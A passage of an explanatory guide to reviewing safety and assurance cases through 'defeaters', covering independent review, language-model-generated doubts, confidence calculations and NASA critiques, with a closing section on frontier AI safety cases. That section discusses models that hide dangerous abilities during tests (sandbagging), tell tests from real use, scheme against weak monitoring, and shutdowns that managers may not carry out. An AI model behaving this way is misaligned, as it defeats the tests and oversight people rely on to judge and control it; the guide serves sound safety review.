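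Independent reviewers have less reason to protect the claims but need time to understand the system. Barrett and colleagues had a team of six, each working about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They spent some of that time reconstructing material missing from the published case, such as a system description and a hazard analysis. They note that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked DeepMind for the missing material. Following Leveson, they set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, because this approach counters the case writers' confirmation bias.

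Each team member read the case alone and wrote down doubts before any group discussion. Together, these notes contained many of the concerns that the team later developed over six weeks of structured work. Members with more experience in AI, AI evaluation or safety assurance found more concerns. At the end, the team returned to the notes and found a few significant points that it had not taken further in the structured work. One was that a model doesn't need to be stealthy if nobody is monitoring it effectively. This is a relevance defeater because even if it is true that the model is bad at hiding its actions, that may not prevent the harm.

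The two readers in Greenwell's study show why one reviewer is not enough. In the vertical separation case, they overlapped only on the inference that the argument kept repeating. Apart from "using the wrong reasons", they marked 13 flaws between them, with none in common. Each marked two passages as ambiguous or misleading, all four different. The reader with more training in logic found a greater variety of flaws.

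It is reasonable to have at least two people search independently, before they read the authors' list of defeaters or talk to each other. They can then compare their results with the authors' list and question the people who operate the system. Barrett and colleagues also recommend individual assessment followed by group discussion, to avoid groupthink. A doubt that appears on every independent list but not on the authors' list deserves particular attention.

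### Doubts from language models

Language models can produce doubts quickly and cheaply, and they had no part in choosing the claims. *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* proposed using them to find defeaters in 2023, and the first tests soon followed. Those tests are now mainly of historical interest because they used models much weaker than those of 2026.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) reported that the model excelled in the notation of eliminative argumentation and could generate various types of defeater. Khakzad Shahandashti (2024) describes the work more fully in *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters*. The model was first asked 22 questions about the notation and then asked for defeaters in nine fragments of assurance cases, eight of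 them adapted from a single publication. Its suggestions were scored on how closely their wording resembled known defeaters and how reasonable they were.

*CoDefeater* (2024), by the Iowa State University group behind the seven-category taxonomy, tested the older GPT-3.5. The model fully matched more than half of the defeaters that people had already identified. It missed some doubts about unstated assumptions, such as whether a monitor was tracking the right signal. That doubt is in effect a relevance defeater, since a monitor can work perfectly while tracking the wrong signal.

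*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reports the most informative test so far. The researchers generated 171 defeaters for two industrial assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN from its own beam. The cases' developers confirmed 25% of the defeaters, or about 43, as reasonable doubts or errors in the argument. This may underestimate the number of useful defeaters, because the developers had an interest in the claims being challenged.

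Viger (2025) reported further results in a talk with the same title. About 52% of the 171 defeaters contained concrete information on the flaw, its location and why it mattered, while about 5% were beyond repair, for example because they were incoherent. In a later study, eight practitioners used the method while developing assurance cases and added about 32% of the generated defeaters to those cases. About 23% of the defeaters in that study came only from people and about 30% only from the model, so neither could replace the other. The practitioners found the model especially useful as a check after their own first pass.

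People find it hard to agree on which generated doubts are good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, reanalysed scores that two experts had given to the defeaters from the 2024 study. The experts had marked each defeater's "what", "where" and "why" as absent, generic or specific. Rohlinger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance:

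| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | CERN |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where it applies | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why it matters | −0.02 | 0.15 |

The experts agreed least on why the doubt matters. For the cruise control, they gave the same mark to 42 of 75 defeaters, and chance alone would have produced about 43 matches. They gave most of these defeaters the top mark for "why", which makes a low kappa more likely, but the result is still a reason not to rely on one person to sort a model's output.

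Rohlinger and colleagues want to automate the sorting with software trained on defeaters that the two experts scored alike. This is risky for relevance defeaters, which often concern something the assurance case leaves out. One of the software's measures, which the researchers call relevance, is how closely a defeater's wording resembles that of the case. "Nurses may misread the screen" shares few words with an argument about static analysis, so it would probably score low on this measure, although it may be the most important doubt about the pump.

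### NASA's objections, and a partial reply

Graydon and Lehman reviewed 14 works on language models and assurance cases and concluded that none had shown the models to be effective. Six of the works tested whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written. The examples came from papers published before the models' training ended, so a model might have been repeating what it had seen. The examples were also small, academic, and missing much of what real safety work requires.

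Graydon and Lehman also object to the usual comparison between a model and an unaided person. If models learn common patterns of defeaters from their training data, engineers could get the same patterns from a checklist. A fair test would therefore compare a reviewer using a model with one using something like Greenwell's list. Graydon and Lehman add that supervising a model is a different task from doing the work, and that nobody knows how well people supervise models.

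Two talks from the same 2025 meeting in Annapolis come closest to a reply, though neither deals with recall. Viger argued that a model's errors create false doubt rather than false confidence, which makes engineers too cautious but not less safe. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, pointed out that people struggle with this work too. He thinks engineers must justify using AI for now, but may later have to justify not using it.

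The recall objection is strong against tests that score a model by how closely its defeaters match published ones, such as *CoDefeater* and the GPT-4 Turbo studies. It is weaker against the 2024 study by Viger and colleagues, because a doubt that developers accept as reasonable is useful even if the model recalled it. But recall would favour familiar doubts over those that depend on the details of one system, as many relevance defeaters do.

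Viger is right about a single mistaken doubt, which takes only the time needed to dismiss it, but a long list of doubts can give false confidence. If a model generates 171 doubts and the developers deal with all of them, everyone may conclude that the search was thorough, even if none of the doubts concerned the main way the system could kill someone.

No published tests of this task appear to use models released in 2026. Even Rohlinger and colleagues, whose paper appeared online in July 2026, worked with the defeaters from 2024. Current models would probably do much better than the old results suggest. None of the studies of generated defeaters counted relevance defeaters separately, so the 25% or 32% of defeaters that were accepted could include many relevance defeaters or almost none. Only Greenwell and colleagues counted them separately, by hand, for the vertical separation case.

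Reviewers who want to use a model can give it the same four steps. They should first supply only the hazard, a description of the system and the verified claims, leaving out the argument so that the model doesn't follow its structure. The instruction could be: "Every claim below is true. Describe ten specific ways this harm could still happen." They can then discard any answer that contradicts a claim and ask the people who run the system about the rest. Reviewers should use the model after their own search and note which doubts came from it.

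## Resolving doubts and weighing what remains

The developers now have to settle the doubt that cold and a headwind together may drain the drone's battery before it arrives. If the doubt is wrong, they can refute it and leave the safety case as it is. If they sustain the doubt, meaning they find that it is right, Bloomfield and colleagues expect them to change the argument, and possibly the drone, or justify accepting the risk.

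### Six outcomes, done well and badly

| Outcome | Done well | Done badly |
|---|---|---|
| Refute the doubt | Weather records show that the route is almost windless on freezing days | The makers repeat the battery test at 20°C |
| Change the claim | "The drone won't lose power" becomes "the drone won't lose power above 5°C", and another claim covers colder days | The makers add "under test conditions", and everyone reads the claim as before |
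| Add evidence | The makers fly into a headwind on cold days and record the charge left on landing | They fly once on a cold, calm day and once on a warm, windy day |
| Change the system | The makers fit a larger battery and repeat the flight tests | They fit a larger battery and keep the old test results, although the drone is now heavier |
| Narrow the permitted use | Staff send samples by road on cold days with a strong headwind | The rule is in a manual, and staff ignore it when a surgeon needs blood |
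| Accept a residual risk | With that limit in force, the hospitals accept that the wind may rise during a flight, because records show this is rare | The hospitals accept the original doubt because a larger battery costs too much |

Developers often try to refute a relevance defeater by restating the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that answering "the battery will run out" with "the battery won't run out" achieves nothing. A useful reply disputes something the doubt depends on. The battery doubt depends on the battery lasting only 22.5 minutes at −5°C and on headwinds of 16 km/h on days that cold. Weather records could rule out the headwinds, but another test at 20°C wouldn't contradict either point.

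New evidence can also confirm the doubt, so the reviewer and the developers should agree beforehand on what result would do so. Otherwise, they may record a flight as successful in the safety case even though the drone landed with 2% of its charge left.

Changing the claim is rarely enough, because cold days still happen even if the claim excludes them. The claim above it must change too, or something else must cover those days. In practice, this often means restricting the permitted use. At −5°C, the drone can complete the 10 km trip only if the headwind stays below about 13 km/h. A limit of 8 km/h would leave 2 km of range in reserve, but the safety case would then need evidence that staff know the wind along the route and obey the limit under pressure.

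A change to the system also brings new claims. Bloomfield and colleagues mention adding a monitor that detects and counteracts the dangerous condition while the system is running. For the drone, this could be software that lands it in a field when the charge falls to 15%. The makers can easily prove that the software reacts at 15%, but that is irrelevant if the drone needs 20% to reach a field.

Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual risks into four classes to decide which doubts may remain. A significant risk is above the threshold for concern on its own, so developers must eliminate or mitigate it. A minor risk is below the threshold, but many of them together might exceed it. For example, ten static analysis warnings that people have to check by hand might be acceptable, but a hundred would not. Minor risks of one kind are manageable if their total stays below the threshold. Negligible risks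 stay below it even when there are many of them. Only manageable and negligible risks may remain at the final assessment.

Suppose the drone's route has 12 cold, windy days a year, with four flights into the headwind on each. Then 48 flights a year would run out of power, which is a significant risk whatever a larger battery costs. The hospitals can only work this out if they know how often cold and wind coincide. With relevance defeaters, the missing measurement is often the one people need to judge the risk, and accepting the risk without that measurement amounts to ignoring the doubt.

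Once developers have changed the case to deal with a sustained doubt, they can mark the doubt "addressed" and keep it as a comment. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest rewriting it as a refuted doubt about the new version. This takes more work, but a reviewer should prefer the rewrite for relevance defeaters, because the developers have to show that the change solved the problem.

### How one open doubt reaches the top claim

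Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, each claim is true, false or unsupported. Unsupported means that the argument for the claim is incomplete or that someone has challenged it. The main rules are:

- A claim is true if its subclaims and sideclaim are all true. Otherwise it is unsupported.
- A claim with nothing beneath it is unsupported, unless the authors have marked and justified it as an assumption.
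- A refuted defeater has no effect.
- A defeater that is sustained or still open makes the claim it affects unsupported, however much evidence that claim has.

Applied to the drone, the rules give this result:

- **Claim:** the drone service is safe for people in the town. (unsupported)
  - **Subclaim:** the drone won't lose power in flight. (unsupported)
    - **Subclaims:** the tested claims about battery life, wind and temperature. (all true)
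    - **Sideclaim:** these tests cover the conditions on the route. (unsupported)
      - *Defeater:* cold and a headwind together may drain the battery. (open)

The tested claims stay true throughout. This is useful in a dispute, because the developers can see that nobody is questioning their tests.

An ordinary defeater only calls a claim into question, so the claim becomes unsupported rather than false. A claim can be false if evidence strongly contradicts it, or if someone sustains an exact defeater, which is the claim's precise negation. Even then, the claim above the false one becomes only unsupported. If the battery claim were false, the drone might still stay in the air for some other reason, such as a spare battery.

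A reviewer can misread these labels in two ways. An unsupported claim looks the same whether someone has confirmed the doubt or nobody has investigated it yet, so the reviewer has to check the defeater's status. And when the authors accept a doubt as a residual risk, the rules treat it as false, just as if they had refuted it. The top claim can then become true without anyone learning anything new about the drone. Reviewers should therefore list the accepted risks separately and read the reason for each.

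The meaning of "unsupported" also depends on how the top claim is worded. Bloomfield and colleagues observe that if the claim is "the system is safe", unsupported means that the case needs more work, but if it is "the argument establishes that the system is safe", unsupported amounts to false. A reviewer is judging the second claim, so an unsupported top claim is a reason to withhold approval even if the drone may turn out to be safe.

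### When the doubt should travel down

These rules only carry doubt upwards. Suppose the authors turned "the drone service is safe" into "the drone won't lose power over the town". A reviewer objects that a drone with plenty of power could still hit a rescue helicopter landing at the hospital. Only the top claim becomes unsupported, and everything beneath it keeps its label, even though the developers may have chosen all their tests to support the wrong claim.

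Bloomfield and colleagues accept this, but their rules don't carry doubt downwards because no calculation can determine which parts of the argument need to change. For instance, the battery tests are still useful after the helicopter objection, but the case may need a new branch about other aircraft. The rules are meant to show whether the argument is complete and which parts are most likely to need work.

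A reviewer should therefore give more weight to a doubt the closer it is to the top claim. Two safety cases may each have one open defeater and an unsupported top claim, but the case whose defeater is further from the top claim may need only another week of testing, while the other may have to start again.

### Eleven doubts out of twelve

In eliminative argumentation, Goodenough and colleagues express confidence as the number of doubts eliminated out of the number identified, which they call Baconian probability. If the drone's makers have listed 12 doubts and eliminated 11, their confidence is "11 out of 12".

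The count shows where confidence comes from and that a doubt is still open, but it is misleading as a score because it gives every doubt the same weight. Suppose the 11 closed doubts are about whether the thermometers were accurate, the stopwatch worked and the staff followed the test procedure. Closing them shows that the three tested claims are true. The open doubt is that those claims don't cover a cold day with a headwind. If that doubt is right, the drone comes down short of the hospital even though the other 11 are closed.

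The count can also change while the drone stays the same. Splitting the thermometer doubt into 20, one for each thermometer, turns 11 out of 12 into 30 out of 31. When a reviewer discovers the headwind problem, 11 out of 11 becomes 11 out of 12, so confidence appears to fall just when people understand the drone better. The earlier figure was too high, but people couldn't have known that from the figure alone.

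Diemert and colleagues offer a better way to combine evidence within eliminative argumentation. They propose writing a rule for each doubt that states which combinations of evidence would resolve it with low, moderate or high confidence, and why. The rule should also state how much residual doubt is tolerable. For the headwind doubt, a rule might allow no more than low confidence until someone has flown the route in cold wind, however many other tests the drone passes. How to combine different degrees of confidence formally was still a research question for them in 2023.

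A reviewer who receives a count of doubts should ask what each open doubt is and what would happen if it were right.

### Adding up the doubts

People can also put a number on their confidence in each claim and use these numbers to calculate confidence in the claim they support. The simplest cautious method is to add up the doubts, where doubt is 1 minus confidence. The doubt in a claim is at most the sum of the doubts in everything it rests on, up to a maximum of 1. This limit holds however the claims depend on one another.

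Suppose the drone's makers add a fourth tested claim, about the charger, and everyone has 0.99 confidence in each of the four. Each claim has a doubt of 0.01, so the total doubt is 0.04 and confidence in the claim they support is at least 0.96. But this leaves out the sideclaim that the four claims cover the hazard. If confidence in the sideclaim is 0.60, it adds a doubt of 0.40. The total doubt rises to 0.44, and the minimum confidence falls to 0.56.

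Most of the remaining doubt is therefore about relevance, and more testing of the four claims would do little to reduce it. Raising each claim to 0.999 would take enormous effort and increase the result only to about 0.60, while raising the sideclaim to 0.90 would increase the result to 0.86.

Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the method for general use in December 2025 because its result falls with every claim added, almost regardless of how the argument works. An argument with 50 claims at 0.99 would score 0.50, even if some of the claims were there to back up others. In a published example about taking an AI system offline after a cyber attack, three subclaims have confidence of 48%, 81% and 56%. The sum of doubts gives zero. Each subclaim assumes that the previous step succeeded, so the right calculation is to multiply the confidences, which gives about 22%.

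In their new method, the calculation depends on how the subclaims relate to each other:

- If they check the same thing in independent ways, people multiply the doubts. Testing at 95% and static analysis at 90% leave a doubt of 5% × 10%, or 0.5%.
- If each covers a separate part of the risk, people take an average weighted by the size of each part.
- If each depends on the one before, people multiply the confidences, as in the cyber attack example.

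They then multiply the result of either calculation by their confidence in the sideclaim. The table compares the two methods for the drone, assuming each of the four claims covers a quarter of the risk.

| Confidence in each tested claim | Confidence in the sideclaim | Sum of doubts | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| 0.999 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

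In the new method, the result can never exceed confidence in the sideclaim, so even perfect proofs of all four claims would leave the drone's result at 0.60. This helps anyone looking for irrelevant claims, provided the authors have written down the right sideclaim and been frank about how much they believe it.

The choice of calculation matters a lot when confidence is low. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, two subclaims each have 49% confidence. Multiplying the doubts, which assumes they are independent, leaves 26% doubt, or 74% confidence. The true figure could be anywhere from 49%, if both subclaims remove the same concerns, to 98%, if they remove entirely different ones. Developers who want a high number have a reason to call their checks independent, so the reviewer should ask why they think so.

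### What happened when NASA tested the numbers

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined whether calculations like these were good enough to help decide if a system should go into service. They collected 12 methods from 15 papers, reproduced the published examples where they could, and then changed the examples to see whether the results still made sense. They kept the original weights and formulas as far as possible so that nobody could blame odd results on a poor choice of settings.

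They found implausible results for nine of the 12. Of the other three, two had no worked example they could reproduce, and one had an example that didn't suit the test. Three of their changes are particularly relevant here:

| Change to the example | Confidence in safety before | Confidence in safety after |
|---|---|---|
| One of 21 hazards now has strong evidence that it is not under control | 0.801 | 0.765 |
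| The authors then describe 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard | 0.765 | 0.079 |
| Confidence that the hazard list is complete falls from 99.9% to 0.1% | 90.0% | 86.4% |

In the first row, good evidence about 20 hazards hides the bad evidence about one, so the method still rates the argument as acceptable. Six of the 12 methods could hide missing or contrary evidence in this way. In the second row, dividing the hazards differently makes the argument unacceptable, even though the system and the evidence haven't changed. Three methods had this problem.

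The third row, from a different method, comes closest to a relevance defeater. If the hazard list is almost certainly incomplete, controlling the listed hazards is only weak evidence of safety, yet the calculated confidence hardly changes.

Another example from Graydon and Holloway shows how true answers can produce a worthless score. In one method, an assessor rates a hazard log by answering questions, including whether an independent person verified it and whether there is information on the competence of the staff. Graydon and Holloway imagined that one engineer wrote the log and another verified it, and that both had a long record of incompetence. Because that record counts as information on their competence, the assessor could confidently answer yes to every question and conclude that the log is highly trustworthy.

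Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody could justify relying on any of these methods to decide which critical systems to deploy. They placed the burden of proof on the inventors, most of whom had offered a single example with a plausible result. They wanted evidence that different people would get similar scores for the same argument, and that systems with higher scores had fewer accidents.

### Replies to the NASA tests

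Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their new method avoids these results, mainly because they calculate nothing until people have judged the argument sound and dealt with its defeaters. Strong evidence that a hazard is not controlled would stop the process before any calculation. They also handle the incomplete hazard list better, because they multiply confidence in the combined subclaims by confidence in the sideclaim. If confidence in the subclaims is 90%, the result is 89.9% when confidence in the sideclaim is 99.9%, and less than 0.1% when it is 0.1%.

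They consider the objection about dividing hazards contrived because they think a good argument divides naturally into parts. This is only partly convincing, because two competent engineers can divide the same hazards differently. The weights in their method are a better answer. Suppose two subclaims at 95% and 50% have equal weight, so their average is 72.5%. Splitting the first into ten parts at 95% would raise the average to 90.9% if all 11 subclaims had equal weight, but would leave it at 72.5% if the ten parts shared the first subclaim's original half of the weight.

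Their main reply also has a drawback. They concede that their averages, like most of the older methods, are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. They rely on people to notice the weak subclaim beforehand and refuse to call it true. Their report sets no minimum confidence for calling a subclaim true, and people are most likely to overlook a weak claim when it concerns relevance. The report also doesn't include the kind of trial that Graydon and Holloway asked for.

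A more modest defence comes from Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*. They accept that experts struggle to give accurate numbers and that software turns rough guesses into results with spurious precision. They therefore treat the numbers as starting points, change one thing at a time, and look at how much the result moves. In their example, a safety case for a train control system, one person had approved almost all of the verification reports, including a 29-page report in under three hours. Casting doubt on all her approvals cut confidence in the top claim by 67.68%. (The decimal places are hard to take seriously, but "about two thirds" is enough to justify checking her work.)

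Reviewers can look for irrelevant claims the same way. They lower confidence in each sideclaim in turn, see which change weakens the result most, and focus on that sideclaim. If the result hardly changes, either the sideclaim doesn't matter or the calculation is wrong, as it was with the hazard list in the NASA tests.

Some researchers want to include doubts in calculations of confidence. In *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Diemert (2026) lists the inability to account for defeaters as a limitation of existing quantitative methods. His alternative, Certus, lets people express belief in phrases such as "very high" and includes defeaters when calculating belief in the top claim. He evaluated it through a series of analyses and a case study.

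For now, confidence figures are useful for deciding where to look but are a poor basis for approving a system. A reviewer who receives a safety case with a confidence of 0.97 should ask whether the calculation included the sideclaims and, if so, what figure they were given.

### Doubts that exist to be knocked down

Besides leaving out awkward doubts, developers can add ones that nobody holds. Gohar and colleagues mention "confidence-inflating" defeaters as one way to undermine the evaluation of a case. The drone's makers could refute 20 doubts such as whether someone held the thermometer upside down, then report that they have eliminated 31 of 32 doubts.

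Counting doubts does not guard against this, but a reviewer can ask two questions. The first is what the developers would have done if a doubt had been right. If they would have done nothing, the reviewer can cross it off. The second is which doubts the developers sustained, because a serious search usually leads to at least a few changes in the design, the claims or the permitted use. If the developers have refuted every doubt on a long list, they may have built an excellent system, but they may also have chosen doubts they knew they could answer.

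Reviewers can abuse defeaters too, by blocking a good system with frivolous objections. Reviewers should therefore have to give reasons for raising a doubt, and developers for dismissing it.

Gohar and colleagues designed Defeater Cards, published in June 2026, to record such reasons. Each card is a form about one defeater. After some basic details, such as its version and status, the form has six headings:

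- **What:** the doubt, the part of the argument it affects, and how people found it.
- **Why:** the reasons for including or dismissing it, the assumptions behind them, and how serious it is.
- **Who:** the expertise of the people involved, and any software they used.
- **When:** the events that could trigger the problem, and how often it occurs.
- **Where:** the component and operating conditions concerned.
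- **How:** the response, the evidence that it works, its limitations, and any residual risk.

The "why" heading is the most useful for a reviewer. Most safety cases don't record the doubts a team left out, so nobody can check whether the team had good reason to leave them out. An entry for the drone might record that someone worried about ice on the propellers, and that the team dismissed the doubt because the drone never flies in cloud or freezing rain. It should add that avoiding those conditions depends on reliable forecasts, and that the team will reopen the question if the hospitals add a route over the hills. A later reviewer can then challenge the reason or notice that the route has changed.

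One of the two completed cards in the paper shows how a response can itself be irrelevant. A drone combines radio signals, radar and a camera to detect other aircraft. According to the card, radar clutter, partly hidden objects, sun glare and partial cloud can make the sensors disagree, and the drone then switches between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The response, to stop the camera pointing too close to the sun, addresses only the glare. The supporting evidence is that results stayed consistent over 50 flights and agreed well with labels assigned by people, but the card doesn't give the rate of missed aircraft before and after the change. Without the form, a reader might have seen only that the makers had fixed the camera, but the card leaves the defeater open and lists missed aircraft as a residual risk.

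Neither completed card is about a dismissed doubt, so neither shows how to write the entry that matters most here. Gohar and colleagues have yet to study how people use the cards, and filling in six headings for every doubt would take a long time. A reasonable rule is to require full cards only for relevance defeaters on the worst hazards, and one line of explanation for each of the rest.

### When a reviewer may stop

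Bloomfield and colleagues call an argument closed when it has no unsupported claims and its authors have refuted every defeater or accepted it as a residual risk. A reviewer shouldn't approve a case before its argument is closed. But an argument can be closed even if nobody attached a defeater to it, so the reviewer still has to judge how well its authors searched for defeaters.

Comparing two independent searches gives a rough estimate of how many doubts remain unfound. Suppose one reviewer finds ten doubts and another finds eight, with five in common. The first reviewer found five of the second's eight, which suggests that the first finds about five eighths of all doubts. Ten is five eighths of 16, so there may be about 16 in total. The two have found 13 between them, so about three remain. (Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way.) The true number is probably higher,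 since both reviewers will tend to miss the difficult doubts. If their lists barely overlap, as happened with the two readers of the vertical separation case, the reviewers should keep looking.

For each of the worst hazards, it is reasonable to stop when all of these are true:

- Every relevance defeater has one of the six outcomes, and someone other than the author has read the reasons.
- The residual risks are negligible or manageable when taken together.
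- A fresh search, by someone who hasn't seen the list, finds nothing that would change the decision.

Sometimes the reviewer can stop much earlier. If a doubt just below the top claim turns out to be right, the rest of the case may support the wrong claim, and checking its evidence is of little use until the developers have rewritten the case.

Reviewers also stop because they run out of time or money. They should then report which claims are still unsupported and which doubts are still open. They should not change those labels just because the review has ended, since a deadline justifies ending the search but adds no evidence about the drone's battery life.

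## Reviewing frontier AI safety cases

A test result for a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) can be accurate but provide little evidence about the hazard, because the model may behave differently in use than in the test. A drone's battery, by contrast, drains at the same rate whether or not anyone is testing it.

### What developers can check

Developers can measure how many benchmark questions a model answers and how often it refuses harmful requests, and they can sometimes prove that one component of its software works as specified. But most of the hazards concern what the model does in deployment, where it has tools, runs for days, and people may try to misuse it. Suppose a model refuses 990 of 1,000 harmful requests on a test list. An attacker could still split a harmful job into twenty innocent-looking steps, none of which resembles anything on the list.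 A proof that the permission software never grants access by mistake doesn't cover damage the model does with access it is supposed to have.

The system that developers test may also differ from the one they deploy. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that DeepMind never made clear whether its case covered only the language model or also the tools, long-term memory and safeguards around it. DeepMind also left unclear whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. Without those details, a reviewer can't tell which system or deployment an accurate test result applies to.

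A capable model can sometimes tell a test from real use. If it hides a dangerous ability during the test (sandbagging), it gets the same low score as a model that lacks the ability. By Good's measure, the low score is then almost no evidence against sandbagging.

True claims about AI can also become false quickly. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the stealth and situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and how people oversee it) that it would need for scheming. But situational awareness also makes a model more useful, so developers have a commercial reason to add it, even though the safety case relies on its absence.

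The outside reviewers judged DeepMind's evidence against two claims. The tests moderately supported the claim that the model didn't reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim the safety case needed, which was that the model lacked these abilities in deployment.

### An argument that an AI can't help with cyber attacks

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to an inability argument, which holds that an AI system lacks the ability to cause a harm. It uses a template for cyber misuse that Arthur Goemans and colleagues published in 2024. The template's top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This rests on two subclaims, that the system wouldn't help people carry out conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of novel ones.

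Nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has invented, so the template relies on people noticing novel attacks after deployment. Barrett and colleagues expanded this part with hypothetical details:

- **Claim:** it takes at most 7 days to detect a novel type of attack and take the AI offline.
  - **Subclaim:** monitoring detects every novel attack within 1 day.
    - *Defeater D1:* novel attacks made without AI have gone undetected for many weeks.
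  - **Subclaim:** the developer updates the safety case within 5 days of detection.
  - **Subclaim:** the developer takes the AI offline within 1 day of the top claim becoming false.
    - **Evidence:** a successful test of the emergency protocol.
    - **Sideclaim:** the test represents real conditions.
      - *Defeater D2:* managers under pressure to keep the system online may not follow the protocol.
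  - **Sideclaim:** the three activities follow one another without delay.

D2 is a relevance defeater. The emergency test may have gone perfectly, but the company risks little in a rehearsal and could lose customers if it shut down for real. Another rehearsal wouldn't show whether the company would go through with a real shutdown. Barrett and colleagues suggest giving an independent authority oversight of shutdown decisions. D1 concerns whether the monitoring claim is true. They think D1 would probably be right, since attackers try to avoid detection and have sometimes succeeded for long periods.

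Another part of the fragment starts from the measured claim that no past novel attack caused losses above $1 billion in the seven days after its detection. From this it draws the useful claim that no novel attack made with AI will cause losses above $1 billion in seven days. Barrett and colleagues mention that the fragment considers only financial harm. Comparing the wording of the two claims exposes two more gaps, which a reviewer could miss even after confirming every loss figure. Past attackers didn't have the AI whose effect is in question. The measured claim also leaves out any damage done before the attack was detected, which could be weeks' worth if D1 is right.

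If the developers can't remove D1, they may want to accept it as a residual risk. They would then have to assess how likely and how severe the harm is, but D1 is about attacks that nobody can yet describe. Barrett and colleagues call this a conundrum and suggest relying more on resilience. They think the same conundrum may apply to many other harms from frontier AI.

Their checklist of defeaters includes two that are easy to miss in an AI safety case. A word such as "uplift" may have a stricter meaning near the top of the argument than in the claims below, so the lower claims are true but too weak to support the upper ones. A developer arguing that a model lacks a dangerous capability may also test it on an unusually hard task, which the model fails even though it could do an easier task that is just as dangerous.

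### Ranking doubts when time is short

A team with dozens of open doubts and a release date has to decide which to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues propose three steps:

1. Start with defeaters that affect the logic of the argument, such as a challenge to a reasoning step.
2. Next, take those that would force the widest changes to the argument or the system, because such changes can make other work useless.
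3. Score the rest, and investigate the highest scores first.

The score is (probability + impact) / effort. Probability is the estimated chance that the doubt is right, impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if someone refuted it, and effort is a relative estimate of the work needed. All three run from 0 to 1, and a team can give each its own weight. With equal weights and hypothetical values, the two defeaters in the example come out like this:

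| | D1: slow detection | D2: ignored protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Impact | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Effort | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score | 1.38 | 0.85 |

Barrett and colleagues would therefore investigate D1 first. But they reach the third step only because they decide that neither defeater affects a reasoning step. D2 challenges the inference that a real shutdown will be prompt because the rehearsal succeeded, which fits their definition of an undercutting defeater. If D2 belongs in the first step, they would investigate it before D1, whatever its score.

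The formula also has a weakness that Barrett and colleagues partly acknowledge. The impact values in their example are about a tenth of the probabilities, so impact hardly changes the result, and they advise teams to check how much the weights affect it. Two invented doubts, each needing an effort of 0.5, illustrate the problem. One is probably right but trivial (probability 0.9, impact 0.01) and scores 1.82. The other is less likely to be right but could invalidate the case (probability 0.3, impact 0.5) and scores 1.60. Multiplying probability by impact would reverse the order, with 0.02 for the trivial doubt and 0.30 for the serious one.

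Another problem with dividing by effort is that it ranks relevance defeaters lower. They often exist because nobody has a practical way to test what matters, so resolving them takes more effort. A team can use the score to plan its week, but shouldn't use it to decide which doubts to leave open at release.

Barrett and colleagues also calculated how much confidence the fragment needs. It has three links from evidence to a claim and four sideclaims, and each of these seven elements requires a judgement. For 95% confidence in the seven-day claim, each element needs about 99.3% confidence, whether people add up the doubts or multiply the confidences. Bloomfield and Rushby's newer method would also multiply the confidences here, so it wouldn't help much. Confidence of 99.3% that managers will shut down a profitable product on time is hard to justify, and the fragment is only a small part of one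 safety case.

Barrett and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, play a panel of 50 experts and estimate the probability of eight defeaters from the template. The model put seven at between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, that models scheme and bypass fine-tuning, at 19%. Over ten runs, the estimates typically varied by 4 to 7 percentage points. This shows that one model gives similar answers to the same question, but not that the answers are right or that independent assessors would agree. The paper gives no figures for agreement between human assessors.

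### A substitution withdrawn for lack of evidence

Companies that buy an AI model need a safety case for their own use of it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through such a case for RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that share workspaces with people. RobotCorp wants an AI coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for its robots. The case's top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

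The team first tried to reuse DeepMind's safety case as a component, as a carmaker might reuse the safety case for a brake controller it buys. This failed largely because DeepMind's claim wasn't relevant to RobotCorp's use of the model. The claim was about deployment inside Google, under Google's oversight, which customers don't get with the model. The outside reviewers' threshold for severe harm was also $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit. Even if DeepMind's claim were true, the agent could still cause a $50 million accident in a RobotCorp customer's factory.

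One step that RobotCorp inherited treated oversight that works on human employees as equally effective on an AI. DeepMind had said that threat modelling and examples supported this step, but the outside reviewers found only a short analogy with human staff. An AI can also work faster than a person and produce more output than people can review.

Nobody had shown the substitution to be false, but RobotCorp's team withdrew it because it contained no quantity and no measurement could count for or against it. They therefore couldn't credit it with any protection in the safety case. They kept it in the file, marked as withdrawn, so that later reviewers could see what had changed.

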